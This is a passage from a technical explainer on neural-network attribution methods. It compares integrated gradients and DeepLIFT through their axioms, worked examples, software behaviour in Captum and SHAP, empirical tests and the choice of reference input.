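- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and neither feature gets credit.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets −1.

The scores are 1 and −1, which add up to the output change of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But x₂ has the same value in the reference and the input, and the output never falls when either feature rises between 0 and 1, so nothing justifies the negative score. A monotone path, on which each feature moves in only one direction, could not produce it, and neither could an average of such paths. The claim taken from Friedman is therefore false for networks.

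The scores can become absurd if the path loops. Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that runs clockwise around the square n times before it takes the straight line to (1, 1). Each lap adds 1 to x₁'s score and subtracts 1 from x₂'s. After 1,000 laps the scores are 1,000.5 and −999.5, which still add up to 1.

To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may have a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their reference values towards their actual values. They proved that, for smooth networks, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

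A smooth network has a limited slope on any bounded set of inputs, so adding a large enough multiple of each feature produces a function that never falls. The proof applies Friedman's theorem to this function, which resembles a cost function, and then uses linearity to subtract the added part. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks, provided that almost all the paths involved meet the kinks only at a negligible set of points. They left open whether the original four axioms restrict attribution to path methods at all when paths may double back.

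### Why the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for the straight line on the grounds that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Suppose two features both go from 0 to 1, but x₁ is larger than x₂ on part of the path. One can then construct a function that behaves like x₁x₂ on that part and is constant elsewhere. The features are interchangeable in this function, but x₂ gets the higher score because x₁ is already larger while x₂ catches up. Only a path on which the two features stay equal avoids this.

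The argument works for features that start at the same value and end at the same value. As Lerma and Lucas observed, symmetry preservation requires nothing in any other case, so a method can use the straight line where the axiom applies and a curve everywhere else. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example for features between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(α) = rᵢ + (xᵢ − rᵢ) × α^((xᵢ − rᵢ)²)

If both features change by the same amount, the exponents are equal and the path is straight. For x₁x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the exponents are 1 and 0.25, and the scores are 0.4 and 0.1. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.25. Both methods preserve symmetry, so the uniqueness theorem is false as stated.

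Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight-line path without a good alternative. But the theorem's failure also matters for methods that people have seriously proposed. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that adapts its path to the network. The paper claims that this method preserves symmetry because interchangeable features stay equal along the path.

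### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the uniqueness claim by adding axioms. Their paper, published in final form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, gives four separate sets of assumptions, each satisfied only by integrated gradients.

| Methods considered | Assumptions that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
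| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, for smooth functions with a Taylor series | Division of products by exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that the scores do not depend on a feature's units or zero point. A temperature should have the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, as long as the network and the reference are converted too. This excludes the curved path above. Doubling the scale of x₂ turns the input (1, 0.5) into (1, 1), where symmetry requires a straight line, so the path to (1, 0.5) must also be straight. The Shapley value also satisfies both axioms in the first row, and is excluded only because it averages over many paths. The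 main reason to require a single path is that it saves computation.

Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (2, 1), the output is 27, so the scores must be 18 and 9. The Shapley values are 17 and 10, which violates the axiom. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi based a uniqueness proof on proportionality in 2020, but it had the same gap as the 2017 proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors who share a profit than for the features of a network.

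Symmetric monotonicity requires that if a network's output is everywhere at least as steep in x₁ as the output of the same or another network is in x₂, then x₁ gets at least as high a score per unit of change. For example, the slope of x₁³x₂ in x₁ and the slope of 1.5·x₁²x₂² in x₂ are both 3x₁²x₂, so the two scores must be equal when the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives 0.75 in both cases, whereas the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.75. For ReLU networks, this characterisation needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that does not use derivatives.

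The last row assumes that simple products are divided according to their exponents, as integrated gradients does in the previous section. Integrated gradients is the only method that divides products this way and also makes the scores for a function the limit of the scores for its Taylor approximations. This result is more a precise description of how the method treats interactions than an independent argument for using it.

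### How far the axioms reach

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method. The path with 1,000 laps shows that the four axioms in their claim about path methods were too weak for that. The repaired theorems exclude such paths, but each relies on a decisive assumption that a reasonable person could reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since no cost-sharing method has all the properties economists consider desirable. In their view, the additional axioms indicate when integrated gradients is the right choice. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

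*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given path, the path integral is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies the paper's own axioms. That leaves the choice of path, including its starting point, the reference. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives the two inputs scores of 0.5 and 0.5 with the reference (0, 0), 0 and 1 with (1, 0), and 1 and 0 with (0, 1). All three results satisfy every axiom above, because the axioms apply only after the reference is chosen.

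## Where the two methods agree and where they differ

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients always agree in a network with a single layer of ReLUs, such as the flat, threshold and minimum networks. As the input moves along the straight line from the reference, every weighted sum in that layer moves at a constant rate from its reference value to its actual value. A ReLU's average slope along the line, which integrated gradients uses, therefore equals its average slope between those two values, which is the Rescale multiplier. The scores can differ when the network has a second layer of nonlinearities.

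### The average of a product

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with two layers of ReLUs:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The reference is (0, 0), where g is 0, and the actual input is (3, 1), where g is 1. The input x₁ affects g through an inner ReLU and then the outer one, so the gradient for x₁ is the product of their slopes. The table lists these slopes along the line from the reference (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1).

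| Part of the line | Slope of the inner ReLU | Slope of the outer ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α from 1/3 to 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α from 1/2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average along the line | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rescale multiplier | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Integrated gradients multiplies the units' slopes at each point and then averages the products, which gives 1/2 for x₁. DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope first and then multiplies the averages, which gives 2/3. Since x₁ changes by 3, its score is 1.5 with integrated gradients and 2 with DeepLIFT. The scores of x₂ are −0.5 and −1, so the total is 1 with both methods.

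The difference has two causes. First, a product of averages is generally not the average of the products. The two slopes average 2/3 and 1/2 along the line, but multiplying these would give only 1/3, because it doesn't account for both ReLUs being active on the same part of the line. Second, DeepLIFT compares only the endpoints. The outer ReLU's weighted sum is 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so its multiplier is 1. In between, the sum first falls to −1/3, because x₂ takes effect immediately while x₁ has to pass its threshold, and the outer ReLU stays off for half of the line.

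Ancona and colleagues accordingly describe DeepLIFT as an approximation of integrated gradients in a single step, and they note that the chain rule does not generally hold for average gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about finite differences, but the inequality they print is actually an equality. If an input x changes a unit h, and h alone changes the output y, then

(Δh / Δx) × (Δy / Δh) = Δy / Δx

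because Δh cancels. In a chain with one input and one unit per layer, DeepLIFT is therefore exact, however many layers there are. The approximation can fail only when a unit combines several influences, as the outer ReLU does here.

### Networks on which the scores coincide

In a linear model every slope is constant, so the place and order of averaging don't matter. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, gradient × input, ε-LRP and occlusion all give the same scores for a linear model if the reference is zero.

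The scores also coincide in ReLU networks without biases, again with a reference of zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved the part of this that concerns integrated gradients. If a network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum by α. No ReLU switches on or off, and the output is also multiplied by α:

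F(αx) = αF(x)

The gradient is therefore the same at every point of the line except the reference, so its average is the gradient at the actual input. Integrated gradients then reduces to xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is gradient × input. DeepLIFT also reduces to gradient × input in these networks, as shown earlier. Without the −1 in g, for example, all three methods give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −1.

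Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that if F(αx) = αᵏF(x), where k is at least 1, integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. The function x₁²x₂ has k = 3, and at (1, 1) gradient × input gives 2 and 1. Dividing by 3 gives 2/3 and 1/3, the scores that integrated gradients assigned in the previous section.

These guarantees cover only networks in which the gradient × input scores sum to the output, either directly or after division by k. A ReLU network without biases can't saturate on the way from a zero reference to the input, so there is no saturation for either method to correct. Most trained networks have biases. Hesse and colleagues propose leaving them out and report that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two areas they tested.

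### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced g to show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with the same outputs get the same scores. They compare it with

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in that f subtracts the 1 after the inner ReLU instead of before it. If x₁ is at least 1, the order doesn't change the output. If x₁ is less than 1, the outer ReLU receives a number that is zero or negative in both networks, so both outputs are 0.

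In f, the weighted sum in the outer ReLU rises steadily from −1 to 1, so the ReLU's Rescale multiplier is 1/2, and DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients.

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The RevealCancel rule gives the same scores for this pair, but a different example shows that it isn't invariant either. The example uses the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) with a reference of zero and the input (3, −2, −0.5). The positive part of the weighted sum is 3 and the negative part is −2.5. RevealCancel gives the positive part a contribution of 1.75, which all goes to x₁, and gives x₂ and x₃ scores of −1 and −0.25.

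Inserting a linear unit u = x₁ + x₂ makes the network compute ReLU(u + x₃), which is the same function. The ReLU now receives +1 from u and −0.5 from x₃. The positive part contributes 0.75, so u has a multiplier of 0.75. Multiplying this by the changes in x₁ and x₂ gives scores of 2.25 and −1.5, while x₃ keeps its score of −0.25. Most of the cancellation now happens inside u, where RevealCancel can't uncover it. Only the scores from before u was inserted equal the Shapley values.

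Rescale gives 3, −2 and −0.5 with or without the extra unit, because the multipliers of consecutive linear steps combine exactly as their weights do. Engineers often merge two neighbouring linear layers to make a trained network faster. Doing so can therefore change the RevealCancel scores but not the Rescale scores.

### Whether invariance should be required

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that doesn't involve the implementation. If an architecture has more parameters than are needed to represent a function, training may arrive at either of two equivalent networks depending on the random starting weights. They consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on those weights. The example of f and g supports them. The two networks give the same output for every input, so the difference between scores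 of 1.5 and 2 can't reflect how x₁ affects the output.

Some common ways of rewriting a network do not change DeepLIFT's scores. One is reordering the units in a layer. Another is doubling all the weights and the bias that enter a ReLU and halving the weights that leave it. The ReLU's output then doubles along with its input, so its multiplier stays the same. But the scores can change when a threshold moves from one side of a nonlinearity to the other, as in f and g.

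The strongest reason not to insist on invariance is that some researchers want to know how a particular network arrives at its output. For someone studying the hidden units, f and g are different networks. But this is a better argument for using DeepLIFT on hidden units than for accepting different scores for the input features.

DeepLIFT's developers did not dispute the criticism. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje write that DeepLIFT uses knowledge of a network's internal structure and could therefore give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks". They accept this in exchange for a faster method and conclude that DeepLIFT may not always be the better choice. The differences are larger in the toy example, where the score of x₁ rises by a third and that of x₂ doubles. *Reliable Explanations or Random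 Noise?* (2026) finds that DeepLIFT violates one of the paper's four axioms for a similar reason: its multipliers depend on the specific paths from each feature to the output.

Invariance alone does not make a method good. Gradient × input is invariant, but it gives scores of 3 and −1 for both f and g, which add up to 2 even though the output rose by only 1. DeepLIFT's lack of invariance matters most when comparing separately trained networks, for example to find out whether they rely on the same features. Their DeepLIFT scores may differ only because their units are arranged differently.

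### Products of activations

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and nonlinearities with one input, but many networks also multiply one activation by another. For example, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, multiplies a signal by a gate value between 0 and 1 to control how much of the signal passes.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 2), both factors rise from 0 to 2, and the product rises from 0 to 4. If the software uses the ordinary derivative at the multiplication, each factor's multiplier is the other factor's value at the input, which is 2. Each factor then gets credit for the full change, 2 × 2 = 4, so the contributions add up to 8 instead of 4.

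One remedy is to average over the two orders in which the factors can change. If a and b are the factors and a⁰ and b⁰ are their reference values, the contribution of a is

½ [(ab⁰ − a⁰b⁰) + (ab − a⁰b)] = Δa · (b + b⁰)/2

The multiplier of a is thus the average of b's actual and reference values. This is the Shapley value for two players, which RevealCancel applies to the positive and negative parts of a sum. In the example, each multiplier is 1 and each factor contributes 2, so the contributions again add up to 4.

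Another remedy is to treat the gate as a fixed weight, so that the signal gets all the credit. According to the deeplift package's documentation, Poerner and colleagues used this approach in tests on language tasks in 2018, following earlier work by Arras and colleagues. DeepLIFT was among the most consistent methods in those tests, but its developers had not studied whether this treatment of gates is appropriate.

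| Treatment of the product | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First factor as a fixed weight | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average over the two orders | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

Integrated gradients needs no special rule for products. It gives x₁ more credit because the first factor starts to rise only a third of the way along the line, after the second has begun to grow. The Shapley values are 2 and 2, the same as under the averaging rule. As with the minimum network, both divisions are defensible, but a total of 8 is wrong because the output changes by only 4.

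### Division, maximum and softmax in current software

The SHAP library, which computes approximate Shapley values, includes a version of DeepLIFT called DeepExplainer. SHAP's documentation describes it as an enhanced DeepLIFT that averages over many references. The deeplift documentation recommends DeepExplainer for networks with gates or attention, because DeepExplain, the software by Ancona and colleagues, uses ordinary derivatives for the multiplications in these networks. As of June 2026, Captum's source code handles products and divisions as SHAP does, by averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can change from their reference to their actual values. It extends the rule to matrix multiplication, where each entry's multiplier comes from the average of the other matrix's actual and reference values.

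Captum also applies this average to functions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers. For the minimum of 1 and 3, with a reference of zero, it gives each input a score of 0.5. If a programmer writes the same function as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies the Rescale rule to the ReLU and gives scores of 1 and 0. Because of this lack of invariance, a user's scores can depend on how the function is written.

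A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, needs its own rule. Suppose two values change from a reference of (5, 1) to (2, 3), so the maximum falls by 2. An ordinary derivative gives all the credit to the second value, which is now the largest, and its contribution is +2 because it rose by 2. SHAP and Captum instead assign a rise in the maximum to the value that is largest in the actual input and a fall to the value that was largest in the reference, so here the first value gets −2. The problem arises only if the reference values in a region differ, and DeepLIFT's developers report that it has rarely mattered in their own work.

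The softmax is harder because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, in a copy from 2024, breaks it into exponentials, a sum and a division, and applies the rules for each step. Captum does the same when a programmer calls the softmax as a function. Both first subtract the largest input from all the inputs, a standard precaution against numbers too large for the computer to represent. This subtraction changes the attribution scores, even though it doesn't change the softmax's outputs.

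If two attention scores rise from (0, 0) to (2, 0.1), the first position's share of the attention grows from 0.5 to about 0.87, an increase of 0.37. After subtracting the maximum, the scores change from (0, 0) to (0, −1.9), so the first score no longer appears to have changed. When the software converts the result back to the original scores, it gives the whole +0.37 to the second score and nothing to the first. But the increase came from the first score, which rose by 2, and the small rise in the second score reduced it. Integrated gradients gives about 0.39 to the first score and −0.02 to the second. The total is correct in both cases, so checking it does not reveal the problem. According to a comment in SHAP's code, the software does not subtract the maximum because this "might mess up the attributions", but the lines below the comment do subtract it.

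Captum uses a different rule if the programmer creates the softmax as a module. This rule assigns the change in each output to the input at the same position, so the first score gets the +0.37. That is more sensible here, but the rule can't credit one position for taking attention away from another.

### What this means for transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention layers depend on matrix products and a softmax. If DeepLIFT used ordinary derivatives throughout, its scores generally would not add up to the change in the output. The newer rules for matrix products are therefore an improvement, but credit can still go to the wrong position at the softmax. If the attention scores are all equal on the reference input, the position with the highest score on the actual input gets no credit through that score.

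Captum's list of operations also omits layer normalisation, the SiLU nonlinearity, and the fused attention function that performs the whole attention step at once. Captum uses ordinary derivatives for these.

Layer normalisation can make the contributions fall far short of the change in output. It shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, so doubling its input leaves its output essentially unchanged. The ordinary derivative in the direction of the input is therefore almost zero. If the reference values entering the layer are zero, the input has changed in exactly that direction, and the contributions that pass back through the layer add up to almost nothing, however much the output has changed. Transformers also have connections that bypass these layers, so the loss is seldom complete. A programmer can avoid the shortfall by building a similar normalisation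 from squares, inverse square roots and products, because Captum has rules for those operations.

Integrated gradients works on all these operations without any rules. Layer normalisation can still make it inaccurate when the reference is zero, because almost all of the change in the output then happens in a tiny part of the line next to the reference, which evenly spaced steps can miss. Using more steps eventually corrects this error, whereas DeepLIFT needs a new rule.

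### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods by testing how well their scores predict the effect of removing features. They call a method sensitive-n if, for every group of n features, the sum of the scores equals the change in the output when those n features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is summation-to-delta with a reference of zero. In the flat network, each input scores 0.5, which meets the condition for n = 2 but not for n = 1, because removing only one input doesn't change the output.

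None of the methods they studied meets the requirement for every n unless the network behaves like a linear model, so they measured how far each one falls short. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random groups of n features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in the output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs. The networks classified handwritten digits (with two architectures and four kinds of nonlinearity), two sets of photographs, and film reviews as positive or negative. They ranged from a very shallow network to Inception V3, a large image classifier.

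DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients performed almost identically in most of these tests, and Ancona and colleagues concluded that DeepLIFT is a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients in practice. On the very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. That network had learned to treat each word almost independently of its context. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

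The clear exception was an LSTM for film reviews, where DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and failed to give meaningful results. Ancona and colleagues attribute this to the gates, where their version of DeepLIFT used ordinary derivatives. This is a good reason not to use that version on an LSTM, but it does not show how the averaging rule for products would have performed.

The test also measures only whether the scores have the right proportions, not whether they have the right size, because multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. And two methods can predict the effect of removing random groups of features equally well even if they give individual features different scores.

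### Scores for hidden neurons

In their 2018 comparison, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje measured the size of the errors directly, using hidden neurons instead of input features. DeepLIFT already computes multipliers for hidden neurons. For integrated gradients, they moved the input along the usual straight line, multiplied each small change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron, and added up the products. They showed that this sum equals conductance, a measure that Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan had proposed earlier that year. The sum is much easier to compute than the original form of conductance.

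One experiment used the digit classifier from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, with a black image as the reference. In each of the classifier's two convolutional layers, the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their reference values were set back to those values. The output was the logit of the top class minus the average logit over all classes. The error is the difference between the actual change in this output and the change predicted from the neurons' scores.

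| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient × difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 s |

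Rescale and integrated gradients were again almost equal, but the plain gradient was too, which suggests that there was little saturation between the reference and the input in this part of the network. The test could therefore hardly have separated the first four methods, and the researchers warn against assuming that the plain gradient would do as well elsewhere.

Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layers reduced the error by 8% in the first layer and by 43% in the second, compared with integrated gradients at 10 steps. This is the best evidence that the choice between the DeepLIFT rules can matter more than the choice between Rescale and integrated gradients. But it comes from DeepLIFT's developers, and from the same small network on which RevealCancel had already done well in 2017.

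More recent results do not settle the matter. *DeepFaith* (2025) proposes a new explanation method and also ranks older ones by ten measures of how faithfully their scores reflect a network's behaviour. The table gives the average ranks of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on three of the paper's twelve tasks; lower is better.

| Task | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.8 | 7.8 |
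| Second | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Third | 8.1 | 4.8 |

DeepLIFT does better on the first task, the two methods perform about equally on the second, and integrated gradients does much better on the third. Because the ranking changes, a method's good result on one network is a poor guide to its performance on another.

### The cost of an explanation

The two methods differ much more clearly in how much computation they need. The table assumes 50 steps for integrated gradients, and its last column covers the case where a user averages the scores over 100 references.

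| Method | Passes with 1 reference | Passes with 100 references |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | not applicable |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 101 forward, 100 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 5,000 forward, 5,000 backward |

The DeepLIFT figures are a minimum because Captum and SHAP rerun the actual input with each reference, which raises the number of forward passes from 101 to 200. DeepLIFT's developers consider its speed especially useful with many references, and Captum's documentation recommends DeepLIFT over integrated gradients for large datasets.

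Running times also depend on the software. In the test on hidden neurons, integrated gradients with 10 steps took about 41 times as long as DeepLIFT with Rescale, but increasing the number of steps to 100 only about doubled that time. Most of the running time evidently went into overhead, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have processed the steps more efficiently. A graphics processor can also compute many steps in parallel, so a user who explains a single image may hardly notice the difference in speed between the two methods.

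Computing time matters far more when a developer uses attribution scores during training, for instance to penalise a network for relying on an unwanted feature, because the software must compute new scores at every training step. Hesse and colleagues cite a case in which integrated gradients made training take thirty times as long. Their networks without biases avoid this slowdown, because a single gradient gives the exact integrated gradients scores for a reference of zero.

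## Choosing the reference input

The choice of reference determines what the attribution scores measure. Sarpong and Commey phrase the question as "Compared to what?" A network that adds its two inputs, y = x₁ + x₂, shows how much this choice matters. For the actual input (0, 1), the output is 1.

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
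| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the two results | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network is linear, so DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give these scores, and the differences come only from the reference. The output is higher than it would be with both features absent, because x₂ is present, and lower than it would be with both present, because x₁ is absent. The average compares the input with an even mixture of the two references, whose mean output happens to equal the actual output.

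### Features that match the reference

In each of the first two rows, one feature scores zero because it has the same value in the input and the reference. For the same reason, black pixels always score zero when the reference is black. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients with a black reference to Inception V4, a large image classifier. The heatmap for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the animal. A reference of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

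Both methods give a score of zero to a feature whose value equals its reference value. This is partly intentional, since a feature that is missing from the input should not get credit for the output. But it is a problem when the reference value is itself meaningful. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of zero, although a value of 0 would be fatal.

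Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the class, from 0 for the digit 0 to 255 for the digit 9. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner. With a black reference, the corner would score zero in every image of a 0, even though its blackness identifies the digit. Sturmfels and colleagues instead used other training images as references, and the resulting heatmaps highlighted the corner. An edge detector that ignored the network produced more convincing-looking heatmaps because it traced the digits, so a plausible heatmap is weak evidence that a reference is a good choice.

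### What counts as neutral

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the reference as a default or neutral input and advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, which takes knowledge of the subject to answer. The deeplift documentation gives a more practical rule that the reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones that matter. It also recommends running the network on the reference to check that the output is as expected.

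Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference on which the network's output is close to zero. The scores then add up to almost the whole output, so one can interpret them without considering the reference. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, a probability near zero is also a neutral prediction. With two classes, however, a neutral prediction is a probability of 0.5, and a probability near zero means the network is confident of the other class. A reference then can't give both a neutral prediction and an output near zero, unless the output being explained is the logit, which is zero when the probability is 0.5.

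Sundararajan and colleagues require the reference to contain no signal, as well as produce a low output, so that whatever the scores highlight belongs to the actual input. A low output alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly change a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With this adversarial image as the reference, the scores would partly reflect the microscope and the hidden changes. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the no-signal requirement, though Sundararajan and colleagues note that black may give cleaner heatmaps of edges.

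For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros. A language network represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and no real word has an embedding of all zeros. They argue that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings during training, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation network, they set all the embeddings to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. Keeping the markers follows the same principle as the rule in the deeplift documentation, because nobody needs to know how much the end-of-sentence marker contributed to the translation.

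### Alternatives to a black image

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references that might avoid the problem with black pixels.

| Reference | How to make it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Give every pixel the same value | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the farther end of the brightness range | It still shows the original image |
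| Blurred image | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Edges and fine texture score higher than smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Draw a random value for each pixel | Some pixels score near zero by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the actual image | The user must choose the strength of the noise |
| Training images | Draw other images from the training data | The scores need many samples to settle |

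The maximum-distance reference changes a pixel with a brightness of 0.2 to 1 and one with a brightness of 0.8 to 0. Every pixel changes, so none scores zero just because of its colour. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph in which a viewer could still recognise the whale, so it does not represent missing information.

Blurring removes detail, which people readily understand as missing information. The deeplift documentation reports that on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, a blurred reference made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gave results that were harder to interpret. The developers suspect that the network was also responding to colour, which a blurred image largely keeps. But a pixel in the middle of a large black area is still black after blurring, so a blurred reference doesn't help with the inside of the whale.

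If the references are made by adding Gaussian noise to the image, averaging the scores over many of them can hide a feature's importance. The noise raises a pixel as often as it lowers it, so in a linear network the positive and negative scores cancel, and every feature's average approaches zero, however large its weight. In other networks, the remaining score comes from the curvature of the function around the image. This is closer to a local measure, like a gradient, than to a measure of what each pixel contributed.

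To compare the references, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred reference did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. This is a weakness of the test, because the value chosen to replace a removed pixel favours references that resemble it. In another test, they removed a box around the centre of each heatmap. All the references then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph. They did not name a best reference.

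### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens to the scores when the same images are stored with different numbers. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and made a second network that compensates for this shift. If m is the shift, w the weights of a first-layer unit and b its bias, the new bias is

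b − (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …)

Every unit then has the same activation as before. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for each digit, and both classify 98.3% of the images correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce the same heatmaps for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient passed this test, but gradient × input failed because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero reference and passed with one set to the smallest pixel value in the data.

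The small network from the start of this section shows why. Subtracting 1 from both features turns the input (0, 1) into (−1, 0), and the compensating network is x₁ + x₂ + 2. With a reference of (0, 0), the scores are now −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. That reference is (1, 1) in the old numbers, so the scores are the same as those in the second row of the table. For the digits, a reference of all zeros was a black image before the shift and a white one afterwards, while the smallest pixel value was black both times.

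Kindermans and colleagues then used shifts that differed from pixel to pixel, and the black reference failed too. In one case, they calculated a shift from a drawing of a cat and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The integrated gradients heatmaps showed a cat with either reference. Of the methods that divide up the output, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it derives its reference from how the data vary, and adding the same shift to every image doesn't change that.

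The cat appears in the heatmap because the reference was not shifted with the data. After such a shift, an image with the same number in every pixel no longer represents a plain image. In the original numbers, it contains a negative of the cat, so the heatmap correctly shows a difference between the digit and the reference. If the reference had been shifted too, the difference x − r and the gradient at every point between x and r would have stayed the same, so integrated gradients would have given its original scores for any constant shift. DeepLIFT, which Kindermans and colleagues did not test, would also have given its original scores, because every unit would have had the same activation and reference activation as before.

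The test shows that a rule such as "use zeros" or "use the smallest value" doesn't define a reference unless we know how the data are encoded. It doesn't show that either method is unreliable when the user specifies the reference as an actual image. The problem remains for gradient × input, because its implicit reference is always zero.

The mistake is easy to make because programmers often subtract the average colour from their images before training. A reference of all zeros, Captum's default, then represents that average colour instead of black. A misplaced cat in an image's heatmap is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that nobody could check a heatmap for audio or text in the same way. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the reference along with the scores for every published attribution, which is even more important for audio and text.

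### Averaging over many references

Instead of looking for one neutral input, a user can compute the scores separately for references r¹, …, rⁿ and average them:

Cᵢ = (1/n) × [Cᵢ(x, r¹) + … + Cᵢ(x, rⁿ)]

For each reference, the scores add up to F(x) − F(r). The averaged scores therefore add up to the output on the actual input minus the mean output on the references:

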